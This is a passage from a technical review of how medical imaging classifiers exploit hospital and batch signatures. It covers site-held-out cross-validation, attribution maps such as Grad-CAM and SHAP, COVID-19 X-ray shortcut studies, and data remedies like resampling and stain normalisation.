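| Three years without progression | Lung (squamous) | 0.589 | 0.485 |
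| Mucus-producing tumour | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Accuracy barely changed for features that pathologists can see in tissue. It stayed the same for the grade of head and neck tumours and for HER2, a protein that doctors test for when choosing breast cancer treatment. It fell slightly for hormone receptors and for telling apart the two main types of breast cancer.

Large losses for ancestry and almost none for tumour grade suggest that the networks had used the hospital to predict ancestry. If the slides had merely looked unfamiliar, grade should have become harder to predict too. *Cyst-X* has a similar example, a network that outlined the pancreas. Knowing the centre helps little in locating a patient's pancreas, and holding out whole centres lowered the network's overlap score on one type of MRI scan only from 86.8% to 86.3%.

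Individual results are less certain than the overall pattern. Some of the mutations were rare, and Howard and colleagues acknowledge that chance could explain some of the changes. Chance may also explain why a few scores fell well below 0.5. The team used a one-sided test, which detects only losses and makes it easier for a loss to count as significant. They justified this choice by the distribution of the results themselves.

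Colour correction did not remove the difference between the two kinds of cross-validation. Depending on the method, 85% to 89% of the predictable features still declined.

In the breast cancer data, the University of Chicago was the only hospital where most patients had African ancestry. A network trained on some Chicago slides and tested on others could learn to associate the hospital's staining with African ancestry. Howard and colleagues therefore expected it to misclassify Chicago patients of European ancestry more often than one trained without Chicago slides.

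It did, and the difference was statistically significant. This is more direct evidence of a shortcut than a fall in AUROC, because the errors went in the direction expected from the shortcut. But only three of the 20 patients had European ancestry. The test also overstates how certain the result is, because it treated 2,206 tiles as separate observations although tiles from one patient resemble each other.

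### When batches and labels coincide

Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014), in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, used simulations to test how accurately cross-validation estimates a classifier's error rate. They took gene activity data from a cancer trial and divided the samples at random into two groups, so no gene really differed between them. They then added a batch effect to the training data and varied how closely the batches matched the groups. For four kinds of classifier, including random forests and logistic regression, they compared the error rate from cross-validation with the error rate on new data without the batch effect.

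On the new data, the classifiers were wrong about half the time at every level of confounding, as expected when there is nothing to learn. The cross-validated error rate was also close to 50% when each batch was split equally between the two groups, but it fell as the confounding increased and reached 0 when each group had its own batch.

Soneson and colleagues next corrected the data with ComBat before cross-validation, setting it to preserve differences between the groups. When batch and group were partly confounded, some of the batch effect looked like a group difference, so ComBat preserved it too, and cross-validation still overestimated performance.

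With complete confounding, ComBat could not preserve group differences, and cross-validation often greatly underestimated performance. The correction gives both groups the same average for each gene across the whole dataset. If 20 of a group's 30 samples are in the training folds and average 0.1 above that common value, the other 10 must average 0.2 below it. Any group difference the classifier learns in training is therefore reversed in the test fold.

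When some genes really did differ between the groups, cross-validation showed no noticeable bias at low and intermediate confounding, and ComBat improved the classifiers. At strong confounding, cross-validation was biased with or without ComBat.

Keeping batches apart cannot help when each group has its own batch, because leaving out one batch removes a whole group from training. *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (2026) describes a case close to this, with gait recordings from people with and without Parkinson's disease. Of the 133 participants, 98 came from sites that supplied only one of the two groups. The other 35 came from Seattle, the only site with both. Within that site, the AUROC was 0.668, and the confidence interval included chance.

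The study also used a check that does not require holding out a site, which was to shuffle the diagnoses and measure what AUROC the classifier could reach without any true link between walking and disease. Shuffling across all participants brought the AUROC close to chance. It remained high when diagnoses were shuffled only within each site, because 98 people were at sites with only one diagnostic group, so their labels could not change. The classifier could therefore reach most of its apparent accuracy using only the difference in diagnoses between sites.

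### Held-out sites compared with new ones

Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, tested whether cross-validation that holds out whole sites predicts a model's performance at a new one. They used 103,438 ECG recordings from five sources, some of which combined several hospitals. They held out each source in turn, trained a model on the other four, and measured its AUROC on the held-out source. They then compared that AUROC with two estimates made using only the four training sources, one from random four-fold cross-validation and one from leave-one-source-out cross-validation.

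The table shows the average error of the estimates and the standard deviation of those errors. A positive average error means the estimates tended to be too optimistic.

| Model | Random folds: average error | Variation | Sources held out: average error | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 0.112 | 0.113 | −0.006 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | 0.040 | 0.026 | −0.030 | 0.034 |
| Logistic regression | 0.047 | 0.041 | 0.001 | 0.045 |
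| Boosted trees | 0.068 | 0.033 | 0.004 | 0.026 |

Holding out sources removed most of the optimistic bias, but individual estimates were still inaccurate. The estimate for the residual network was typically off by about 0.14 in either direction. With only five sources, the average errors are also uncertain.

More recent studies tend to report only half of this comparison. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* (2026) tested classifiers that identify the cause of a respiratory infection at seven hospitals in Sichuan, China. The average AUROC was 0.770 in internal validation and 0.684 when each hospital in turn was held out. The study calls the second test "quasi-external validation" because all seven hospitals followed the same protocol and used the same laboratory procedures. It included no hospital outside this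 group, so it could not check whether 0.684 was still too high an estimate for other hospitals.

*ECTIL* (2025), which measures immune cells in breast tumours, allows the full comparison because it divided slides from the Cancer Genome Atlas into folds by medical centre and then tested the models on separate groups of patients. But a single comparison can mislead when the groups are small. In *Prediction of homologous recombination deficiency from routine histology*, a classifier of a DNA-repair defect in pancreatic cancer had an AUROC of 0.58 ± 0.22 in cross-validation and 0.81 ± 0.14 in an outside collection. Errors that large could hide a considerable bias in either direction.

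### Objections to keeping sites apart

With few sites, even the best folds can be badly unbalanced. Suppose site A in the earlier example had 70 positives instead of 25. The best assignment would stay the same, but the objective would rise from 0 to 1,350. The fold with A and F would hold 75 of the 135 positives, so the model tested on it would have only 60 to learn from, while the models tested on the other folds would each have 105.

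Howard and colleagues obtained perfectly balanced folds for 32 of their 58 features and seriously imbalanced folds for seven. Those seven were all in colorectal cancer, where fewer hospitals had contributed. For one genetic feature, microsatellite instability, a single fold held more than three quarters of the patients, yet accuracy did not fall significantly, so imbalance does not always distort the result. Leinonen and colleagues write that with only two or three hospitals, removing one makes the estimate too pessimistic because the training data lose much of their variety, though they consider this safer than an estimate that is too optimistic.

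Keeping sites apart can also hide real biology. If a mutation changes a tumour's appearance in a way that occurs at only one hospital, a model trained elsewhere cannot learn it, and the resulting drop in performance looks the same as one caused by losing a shortcut. *The IQ-Motion Confound in Multi-Site Autism fMRI May Be Inflated* (2026) makes a related point about using IQ to predict how much people move during a brain scan, holding out each of 19 sites in turn. Sites differ in how much people move overall, so a prediction can fail at a new site even if IQ and movement are related within every site. A poor score on held-out sites therefore shows that the model does not transfer, but not why. Knowing that it does not transfer may be enough for a developer who wants to use it at new hospitals.

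Keeping sites apart in cross-validation changes only the estimate of accuracy. Developers usually train the final model on all the sites, so it can still learn to rely on where the data were collected. Howard and colleagues warn that a model may keep biases learned from a hospital's staining even if it passes an external test.

Finally, all the folds may share a feature of the whole dataset, such as a scanning protocol or a rule for choosing patients. Holding out one of the seven Sichuan hospitals cannot reveal whether a model depends on the protocol they all share. The review *Artificial intelligence and triple negative breast cancer* therefore recommends site-level validation but puts more weight on testing a finished model on independent groups of patients.

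That independence can be hard to verify. *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology* took its external test slides from a different archive but could not match the two archives' hospital codes, so some hospitals may have supplied both training and test slides. With foundation models, a hospital absent from the classifier's training folds may still have supplied slides for pretraining. Zhang and colleagues left this overlap out of their audit because developers usually do not release the pretraining data.

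## Input attributions as a way to detect reliance on site

Cross-validation that trains and tests on different sites can show that a classifier loses accuracy at a new site, but not which features it relied on. Attribution methods are meant to identify those features. They give each part of an input a score, called an attribution, for how much it contributed to the model's output. A saliency map displays these scores as an image, usually a heatmap laid over the X-ray or slide.

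Developers audit a model by studying attribution maps for many images to find out whether it relies on something irrelevant, such as a hospital's side marker. Doctors look at the map for one patient to judge whether that prediction is wrong. The evidence for auditing is better than the evidence for checking single predictions, though most of the auditing evidence concerns shortcuts that somebody already suspected.

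### How the maps are calculated

Grad-CAM uses the last grid of features in a convolutional network. In the DenseNet-121 network that Chapagai and colleagues trained, an X-ray of 320 × 320 pixels ends up as a grid of 10 × 10 cells with 1,024 channels, each of which responds to a different pattern. Let $A_k(u,v)$ be the value of channel *k* in cell (*u*,*v*), let $z_c$ be the network's score for class *c*, and let the grid have *H* rows and *W* columns. Grad-CAM calculates

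$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_k(u,v)},\qquad L_c(u,v)=\max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(u,v)\right)$$

The derivative measures how much the score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly, so $\alpha_k$ is the channel's average influence on the score. In each cell, Grad-CAM multiplies each channel's value by its $\alpha_k$, adds the results, and replaces negative totals with zero. It then enlarges the map to the size of the X-ray. Each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, so the map cannot show fine detail.

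SHAP takes a different approach, based on a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among the members of a team. In principle, it adds the parts of the input to a reference input one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each part the average change it causes. An image has far too many pixels for this, so researchers use approximations. One of them, Expected Gradients, gives pixel *i* of image *x* the attribution

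$$\phi_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\ \alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The software picks a reference image *x′* from a collection *D* and blends it with *x* in a random proportion α. It measures how sensitive the output *f* is to pixel *i* in the blended image, and multiplies this by the difference between *x* and *x′* at that pixel. It repeats these steps many times and averages the results to get the pixel's attribution. The attributions of all the pixels add up to the difference between the output for *x* and the average output for the reference images.

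Attributions depend on the choice of reference images. Suppose a model's output is the product of two pixel values, and the image has the values 2 and 3. With a reference of 0 and 0, each pixel gets an attribution of 3. With a reference of 0 and 3, the first pixel gets 6 and the second gets 0, because the second pixel is the same in the image and the reference. Likewise, a hospital marker that looks identical in the image and in every reference image gets no attribution, even if the model relies on it.

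LIME, a third common method, hides random combinations of patches of the image and records how the output changes. It then fits a linear model to the results and uses each patch's weight as its attribution.

### Why a class activation map repeats the score

Many convolutional networks, including DenseNet-121, end with global average pooling, which averages each channel over the whole grid. A linear layer then multiplies the averages by weights $w_{kc}$ and adds a constant $b_c$, called the bias:

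$$z_c=b_c+\sum_k w_{kc}\,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}A_k(u,v)$$

A class activation map applies the same weights to each cell separately, so that $M_c(u,v)=\sum_k w_{kc}A_k(u,v)$. Changing the order of the two sums in the formula for the score gives

$$\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}M_c(u,v)=z_c-b_c$$

The average of the map is therefore the score minus the bias. In such a network, the derivative in the Grad-CAM formula is $w_{kc}/(HW)$ in every cell, so Grad-CAM produces the same map with the negative values removed and the rest divided by *HW*. Chapagai and colleagues checked this on eight X-rays. After rescaling, the two maps differed by at most 0.0000153, while the highest value was 31.25.

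Suppose a map has four cells with the values 6, 1, −2 and −1. Their average is 1, and adding a bias of −2 gives a score of −1, or a probability of about 27%. A map with the value 1 in all four cells gives the same score. The map shows where the evidence lies, but its overall strength gives no information beyond the score. A confident prediction must have strong evidence somewhere in its map even when it is wrong, so a strong map is no reason to trust the prediction more.

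### COVID-19 classifiers

The best-known successful use of attribution maps in this field is in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020). Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken all their positive images from one source and all the negatives from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

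DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt this situation with two datasets.

| | Images with COVID-19 | Images without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408 images from scientific publications and websites | 112,120 images from the NIH |
| Dataset II | 1,596 images from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270 images from one hospital in the same region |

These are the collection sizes before the team removed unsuitable images, such as side views. Dataset II was supposed to be a fairer test because both of its sources came from the same region and research team.

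The networks trained on Dataset I had a high AUROC on new images from that dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. A fall in AUROC from almost 1 to about 0.75, for example, halves the advantage over guessing. Networks trained on Dataset II also did well on their own dataset and poorly on Dataset I, so taking both groups from one region had not solved the problem.

The team tested other explanations for the loss of performance. Simpler models did no better. Many images in Dataset I came from publications and probably showed obvious disease, whereas patients in Dataset II counted as positive after a laboratory test, even if their lungs looked normal. But the loss remained when the team counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

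The team made attribution maps with Expected Gradients, using images without COVID-19 as references. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as hoped, but many also highlighted side markers, arrows drawn on the published images, the edges of the frame, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not normally look for COVID-19 there. The markers differed in style between the sources, and the edges probably reflected how patients had been positioned.

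The team also trained a generative adversarial network to make COVID-19-negative X-rays look as if they came from the positive group, and vice versa. In this method, one network alters images while another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and training continues until the alterations are convincing. The version used here, CycleGAN, is also trained to convert each image back, which discourages unnecessary changes. The results show what would have to change in an image for it to look as if it came from the other group.

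The generated images had cloudier or clearer lungs, which fits the disease, but they often had different side markers and borders as well. The classifiers reliably assigned them to the new group, so the features they used were mostly among those that changed. This doesn't show how much each feature mattered, because the generator changed them all together. The generator also learned the differences between the two groups, and a classifier need not use all of those.

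To test single features, the team edited the X-rays directly. In one pair of images, swapping the side markers lowered the log-odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the positive image and raised them by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplies the odds by about a million. For comparison, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's log-odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's log-odds more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the frame, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the log-odds by 6.57, and again only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

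These edits are much stronger evidence than the maps alone, because they show what happens when one feature changes. The maps suggested what to edit. The patient's position, like the chest tubes in the NIH images, is a shortcut that an external test can miss, because it differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to the Allen School (2021), the team's computer science department at the University of Washington.

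DeGrave and colleagues concluded that developers should examine medical models with such methods before hospitals use them. A developer who doesn't suspect a site effect has a harder task than DeGrave's team did, because the team already knew that its two data sources differed, and Zech and colleagues had already mapped the regions that revealed a hospital and found markers among them.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

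Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied that harder task by deliberately building shortcuts into models. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. For the hand X-rays, the model had to estimate bone maturity, and the team added an artificial feature (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to all the training images of children before puberty.

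To check that a model relied on the shortcut, the team added the shortcut to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as relying on it if more than 85% of these images switched to the class linked with the shortcut, and as normal if fewer than 10% did. They then compared maps using a measure of visual similarity, where values of 0.2 to 0.4 are weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high.

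The table shows the results for the tag in hand X-rays. The "ideal map" highlights the tag and nothing else.

| Comparison | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on images with the tag, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on images with the tag, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
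| Shortcut model against normal model, on images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

When the images contained the tag, the shortcut model's maps highlighted it. But the normal model's maps highlighted it nearly as much, so a developer could easily reject a sound model. One possible reason is that a tag can slightly influence a model's score without changing the predicted class. The methods could not reliably reveal reliance on the blurred background, even when the team knew it was there.

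The last row represents the case of a developer who does not know about the tag and looks only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps would not alert such a developer. The results clearly support this for Guided Backprop, whose maps looked much the same for both models. The other methods produced maps that were only weakly similar between the models. However, the maps of two normal models might differ just as much, and without that comparison it is hard to know what the weak similarity means.

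The team also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend each of several models that classified dog breeds for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. Participants who saw only the predictions of a shortcut model gave it a median rating of 4. Those who also saw SmoothGrad maps gave it 3, whether or not the team had warned them about possible shortcuts. Only one group rejected the model, with a median of 2. Its members knew about the possible shortcuts and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a model responds to a concept chosen by the user.

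In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argued that these similarity scores were hard to interpret. In an artificial example, heatmaps of pure noise scored almost the same as perfect ones on two of the three measures. For each of three shortcuts, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, all on images of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier, in place of a human viewer, to tell from a single heatmap which kind of model had produced it, and tested it on heatmaps from models it had not seen.

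The classifier was right for 80% of the heatmaps when the shortcut was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise added to every pixel, compared with 50% for guessing. It often succeeded even on images without the shortcut, including 86% of those from the affected class when the shortcut was noise. The heatmaps therefore contained information about the shortcut, though Cardozo and colleagues say people often cannot see this information.

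This answers part of the objection, but it does not give developers a way to find an unknown shortcut. The classifier had learned from dozens of models with the same shortcut it was meant to detect, and someone who could build such models would already have a particular shortcut in mind.

### Shortcuts spread over the whole image

An attribution map can highlight a side marker because the marker is in one place, but many site signatures are spread across the image. A scanner may add noise everywhere, and a laboratory's stain colours the whole slide.

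Suppose a hospital's slightly brighter images raise a network's log-odds by 5, and every pixel of a 320 × 320 image contributes equally. Each of the 102,400 pixels then gets an attribution of about 0.00005. If a shadow covering 1,000 pixels raises the log-odds by 2, each of its pixels gets 0.002, about 40 times as much. The shadow stands out on the map, although the brightness had a larger effect on the prediction. If the software sets the lowest value on the map to black, the even contribution from the brightness disappears.

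An image-wide difference between sites can also produce an attribution map that looks medically sensible. If hospitals differ in image contrast, the difference may be easiest to detect where the dark lungs meet the ribs. If a network uses contrast to identify the hospital, its map would then be centred on the lungs.

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for such differences without using maps. They took 46,894 normal X-rays from one hospital and altered the contrast or sharpness of half of them. Because every X-ray was normal, a network trained to tell the halves apart could learn only the alteration. They then tested the network on collections of COVID-19 X-rays. If it could separate positive from negative images, the two groups must have differed in contrast or sharpness.

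On COVIDx, a widely available public collection, the AUROC was 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. On three collections assembled by medical professionals, these AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. A COVID-19 classifier trained on COVIDx had an AUROC of 1.00 internally and 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three collections. A classifier trained on images from a single health system, where positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals in the same months, had an AUROC of 0.78 internally and 0.75 to 0.79 externally.

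The method tests only the data, so it can show that a shortcut was available but can't show whether the classifier used it. COVIDx may also contain other shortcuts, such as markers. But developers can run this check before training, and it can detect a kind of shortcut that attribution maps tend to miss. They do have to guess which property of the image might be responsible.

### Flagging single wrong predictions

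A hospital that shows doctors a heatmap beside each prediction hopes they will notice when the model relies on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether where the evidence lies on a heatmap can reveal individual errors at a new hospital. They used NIH X-rays to train two networks, the convolutional DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. They tested both on 21,834 X-rays from the NIH, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. With up to 12 findings per X-ray, this gave 303,768 decisions per network.

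The first test was whether the highest point of each Grad-CAM map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined. For 520 findings at Stanford, the rate was 57.5% for the DenseNet, 38.1% for the transformer, and 88.8% for other radiologists who marked the same findings. Performance varied greatly between findings. The DenseNet's maps located an enlarged heart in 96% of cases at the NIH, but thickening of the lining of the lungs in only 5% of cases in Hanoi.

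The team summarised each map in one number, its anatomical enrichment, which is the share of the attribution that fell on the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest occupied. If 90% of the attribution falls on a chest that takes up 60% of the image, the enrichment is 1.5. A value of 1 means that the attribution is no more concentrated on the chest than elsewhere.

Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms, so there were many errors to detect. But the DenseNet's median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site for both correct and wrong flags. The maps for most false alarms were centred on the chest, like those for real disease.

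The table shows how well different measures separated the DenseNet's correct flags from its wrong ones. The confidence margin is how far the predicted log-odds lay above the flagging threshold. The last row shows the result of adding enrichment to an error detector that used the margin and the agreement between predictions for the image and its mirror image. The team fitted the detector on separate NIH patients.

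| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags that were wrong | 64% | 47% | 57% |
| AUROC of the confidence margin | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| AUROC of enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Change in the detector's AUROC from adding enrichment | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

For the transformer, adding enrichment changed the AUROC by 0.000 to 0.005. The upper confidence limit on the gain was at most 0.011 for both networks at every site.

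In Hanoi, adding enrichment made the DenseNet's error detector clearly worse. At the NIH, flags with more concentrated maps had been slightly more likely to be wrong, after accounting for the network's confidence, so the detector counted concentration as evidence of error. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more likely to be right. LIME and SHAP changed in the same direction, so the reversal was not specific to Grad-CAM.

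Much of the reversal probably came from a change in which findings the network flagged. Suppose maps for an enlarged heart are always concentrated on the chest, while maps for thickened lung lining are more spread out. If the heart flags are mostly wrong at one hospital and mostly right at another, concentration will seem to predict errors at the first and correct flags at the second, even if it can't distinguish right from wrong among the heart flags. Consistent with this, the DenseNet's median AUROC for enrichment within single findings was close to chance at both the NIH (0.51) and Hanoi (0.53).

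Refitting the detector with local labels removed the harm but did not clearly improve results for flagged findings. It helped somewhat with diseases the networks had missed, raising the AUROC by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of network and outside site. A hospital with enough labelled cases to refit the detector could instead use them for recalibration, which Chapagai and colleagues consider a better use.

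The maps changed almost completely when the team replaced the last layer's weights with random ones, so the result is not due to maps that ignore the model. But the study tested only one property of the maps, and a shortcut inside the chest, such as a tube or a difference in contrast, would count as plausible. The study did not identify which errors came from reliance on the site, and no doctors took part, so it cannot show how they would respond to the maps. For now, a model's confidence is the better warning sign, although a modest one. Keeping only the more confident half of the DenseNet's flags in Hanoi reduced the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it only to 50%.

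### Auditing a model over many images

An audit can average over many images and does not have to be right about each one. Adebayo and colleagues advise developers who suspect a visible shortcut to take images that contain it and make attribution maps for the class they think it predicts. They also had false alarms, so a highlighted tag does not prove that the model relies on it. The tests by DeGrave and colleagues suggest then swapping or removing the suspected feature and comparing the effect with that of random changes.

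Newer methods replace looking at maps one by one with statistics for the whole dataset. OSCAR, which Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, compares three networks:

- the network under audit
- a network trained for the same task on balanced data, in which the suspected attribute does not predict the label
- a network trained to predict the attribute itself.

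The software divides each image into regions and ranks them by their attribution. For each network, it then takes the median rank of each region over all test images. If the audited network relies on the attribute, its ranking should resemble that of the network that predicts the attribute. Some resemblance is normal, because both networks look at the same anatomy. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation, which removes whatever the balanced network's ranking can explain:

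$$\rho=\mathrm{corr}(e_T,e_A),\qquad e_T=R_T-\hat R_T(R_B),\quad e_A=R_A-\hat R_A(R_B)$$

$R_T$, $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the rankings from the audited, attribute and balanced networks, and $\hat R_T(R_B)$ is the best linear prediction of $R_T$ from $R_B$.

In one experiment, the networks had to detect fluid around the lungs in Stanford X-rays, and the attribute was the patient's sex. In the most biased training set, 99.5% of the images showed either a woman with the disease or a man without it. OSCAR's partial correlation for this set was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the type of network and the choice of regions. It fell towards zero as Achara and colleagues added more images that broke the pattern. The AUROC of a probe for sex hardly changed over the same range. For one type of network, it was 0.924 with the most biased training data and 0.909 with balanced data. OSCAR thus tracked how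 much the networks used the patient's sex, whereas the probe measured only whether they encoded it.

The team also used the results to reduce the weight of the suspect regions in a network that recognised blond hair in photographs. Gender was the shortcut there. Accuracy in the worst-affected group rose from 21% to 75%, while moving the regions at random before reducing their weight had almost no effect on average. This is good evidence that OSCAR had found regions that mattered. On the X-rays, the same step raised accuracy in the worst group from 26% to 30% for one type of network and lowered it slightly for another. Achara and colleagues think that the signs of sex are spread over much of the X-ray, and that the disease has no fixed position either.

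These experiments don't show that OSCAR works for sites, but a developer could try it by replacing sex with hospital. The developer would need to know which hospital each image came from and have enough images from each hospital to train a balanced network. Balancing is impossible when every positive case comes from one source, as in the COVID-19 datasets. The method also assumes that the same region shows roughly the same anatomy in every image. This is reasonable for X-rays and aligned brain scans but not for tissue slides, which have no standard layout.

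Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, looked for shortcuts inside a network instead of in the image. They studied MedCLIP, a foundation model trained on chest X-rays and medical reports. Without changing the model, they attached 17 simple classifiers to successive stages of its image network, each trained to detect a disease. For each stage, they measured confidence as the distance between the predicted probability and 0.5.

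In earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts, noise across the whole image affected confidence in early layers, while a coloured square affected it in later ones. The depth at which confidence rises might therefore indicate what kind of shortcut a model uses, including kinds that a heatmap cannot show.

For collapsed lung in NIH images, confidence stayed low until the 13th stage and then rose, most for patients with the disease. Among patients without it, confidence was higher in images labelled as showing a chest drain. Pedersen and colleagues consider this consistent with a localised shortcut. But confidence also rose late in patients who had the disease and no drain, so a late rise could mean only that the network recognises the disease itself at that depth. The final classifier's AUROC was 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for those without. The team cites a much larger gap for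 an earlier network, which scored 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without.

The evidence about scanners is weaker still. In Spanish X-rays, confidence for collapsed lung rose at the third stage, as it would if the network responded to scanner noise. However, the test set had only four positive cases from one of the two manufacturers, and that manufacturer's images also had an "R" marker in the corner. For enlarged heart, which had many more cases, the two manufacturers' curves were similar and showed no sign of a shortcut. Some drain labels were also wrong. Software had labelled the images without collapsed lung, and when the team checked five of the images, three labelled as having no drain did contain one.

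## Remedies applied to the data

To keep a network from relying on the site, researchers can collect or select data so that site and label are unrelated, or alter the data so that the sites look alike.

### Balancing sites and labels at collection

Researchers who control the order of work can put patients and controls in every batch. In the ovarian cancer study, this would have required only a random running order. Yet *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects* describes designs in which each batch holds a single treatment as "extreme yet not uncommon". Hospitals are harder to balance because a specialist centre may have to recruit healthy people it would not normally see.

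Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, give a formula from which one can work out what imbalance costs. Suppose researchers compare the average of some measurement between groups A and B, and site *i* supplies $n_{iA}$ and $n_{iB}$ people. The effective sample size is ν if they compare people only within sites, and $\nu_0$ if the site makes no difference:

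$$\nu=\sum_i\frac{1}{1/n_{iA}+1/n_{iB}},\qquad \nu_0=\frac{1}{1/n_A+1/n_B}$$

With two groups, the ratio ν/ν₀ equals 1 − V², where V is Cramér's V between site and group. The table shows this ratio for 96 people from two sites.

| Site 1: healthy, diseased | Site 2: healthy, diseased | V | ν | ν/ν₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24, 24 | 24, 24 | 0 | 24 | 100% |
| 36, 12 | 12, 36 | 0.5 | 18 | 75% |
| 40, 8 | 8, 40 | 0.67 | 13.3 | 56% |
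| 48, 0 | 0, 48 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

At V = 0.5, a study needs 128 people to provide as much information as a balanced design with 96. At V = 1, no sample size is enough. The formula applies to comparing averages, so it is only a rough guide to how many samples a neural network needs.

### Measuring the same samples repeatedly

Scanning the same tissue on several machines, as with the 48 slides in *SCORPION*, rules out differences between patients, but the same number of scans then covers fewer patients. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) used 323 lung cancer specimens and six scanners, one of them at two magnifications. The resulting 2,261 scans could otherwise have covered seven times as many patients.

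Stains are harder to compare, because each stain needs its own slice of tissue. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* uses the public PLISM dataset, which combines 13 staining protocols with seven scanners, giving 91 slides of the same 46 tissue types. The slices for different stains are neighbours, so they show the same structures but not exactly the same cells.

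### Resampling existing data

Researchers can balance an existing dataset by discarding samples until every site has the same label rate. Zech and colleagues did this, and internal and external scores were almost equal on the balanced dataset.

Equalizing the pneumonia rates of the full Mount Sinai and NIH collections in this way would require discarding many images. Lowering Mount Sinai's rate to the NIH's 1.2% would mean keeping only 341 of its 14,515 pneumonia images. Raising the NIH's rate to Mount Sinai's 34.2% would mean keeping all the NIH's pneumonia images but only 2,599 of its 110,767 others, which would discard 70% of the combined collection.

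The alternative is to keep every image and draw some more often than others during training. An NIH pneumonia image would then need a weight of 8.5 and a Mount Sinai one a weight of 0.3. The network would see the same few NIH patients repeatedly, which adds no new examples of the disease. The effective sample size, calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, would be only about 2,500 for the 15,868 pneumonia images.

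Neither approach works if a site has no samples with one of the labels. Balancing also leaves the site signature in the images, so a network can still fail on an unfamiliar scanner. It can balance only recorded variables.

### Stain normalisation

Stain normalisation recolours slides to resemble a reference slide. A widely used method, which Marc Macenko and colleagues published in 2009, relies on the Beer–Lambert law: each additional amount of dye absorbs the same fraction of the remaining light. Hong (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees*, writes the law for a pixel as

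$$I=I_0\,e^{-Wh}$$

*I* is the light that reaches the camera in red, green and blue, and $I_0$ is the light that would reach it without tissue. The two columns of *W* describe how strongly haematoxylin and eosin absorb each colour, and *h* holds the amounts of the two dyes.

1. The software converts each pixel to optical density, −log(*I*/*I*₀), which equals *Wh* and so rises in proportion to the amount of dye. It drops pixels that are almost clear.
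2. Each remaining pixel is a point in three dimensions, one per colour. The software finds the plane that fits these points best, using singular value decomposition.
3. Within the plane, pixels with mostly haematoxylin lie in one direction and pixels with mostly eosin in another. The software takes nearly the most extreme directions, usually the 1st and 99th percentiles of the angle, as the columns of *W*.
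4. It solves for the two dye amounts at every pixel.
5. It rescales each dye so that its 99th percentile matches the reference slide's, then rebuilds the image using the reference slide's *W*.

If the 99th percentile for haematoxylin is 2.0 on a slide and 1.5 on the reference, the software multiplies every haematoxylin value by 0.75. This is the right correction if the laboratory stained the slide too long. But unusually dark nuclei can also be a sign of cancer, and the method would lighten those too.

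In *Staining normalization in histopathology*, Khan, Härkönen and colleagues (2026) sent slices from the same blocks of skin, kidney and colon to 66 laboratories in 11 countries for staining, and kept other conditions constant. They then compared eight normalisation methods. The table shows how far the images were from the reference, measured by Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features a standard image network extracts. A lower distance means a closer match.

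| Method | Skin | Kidney | Colon |
|---|---|---|---|
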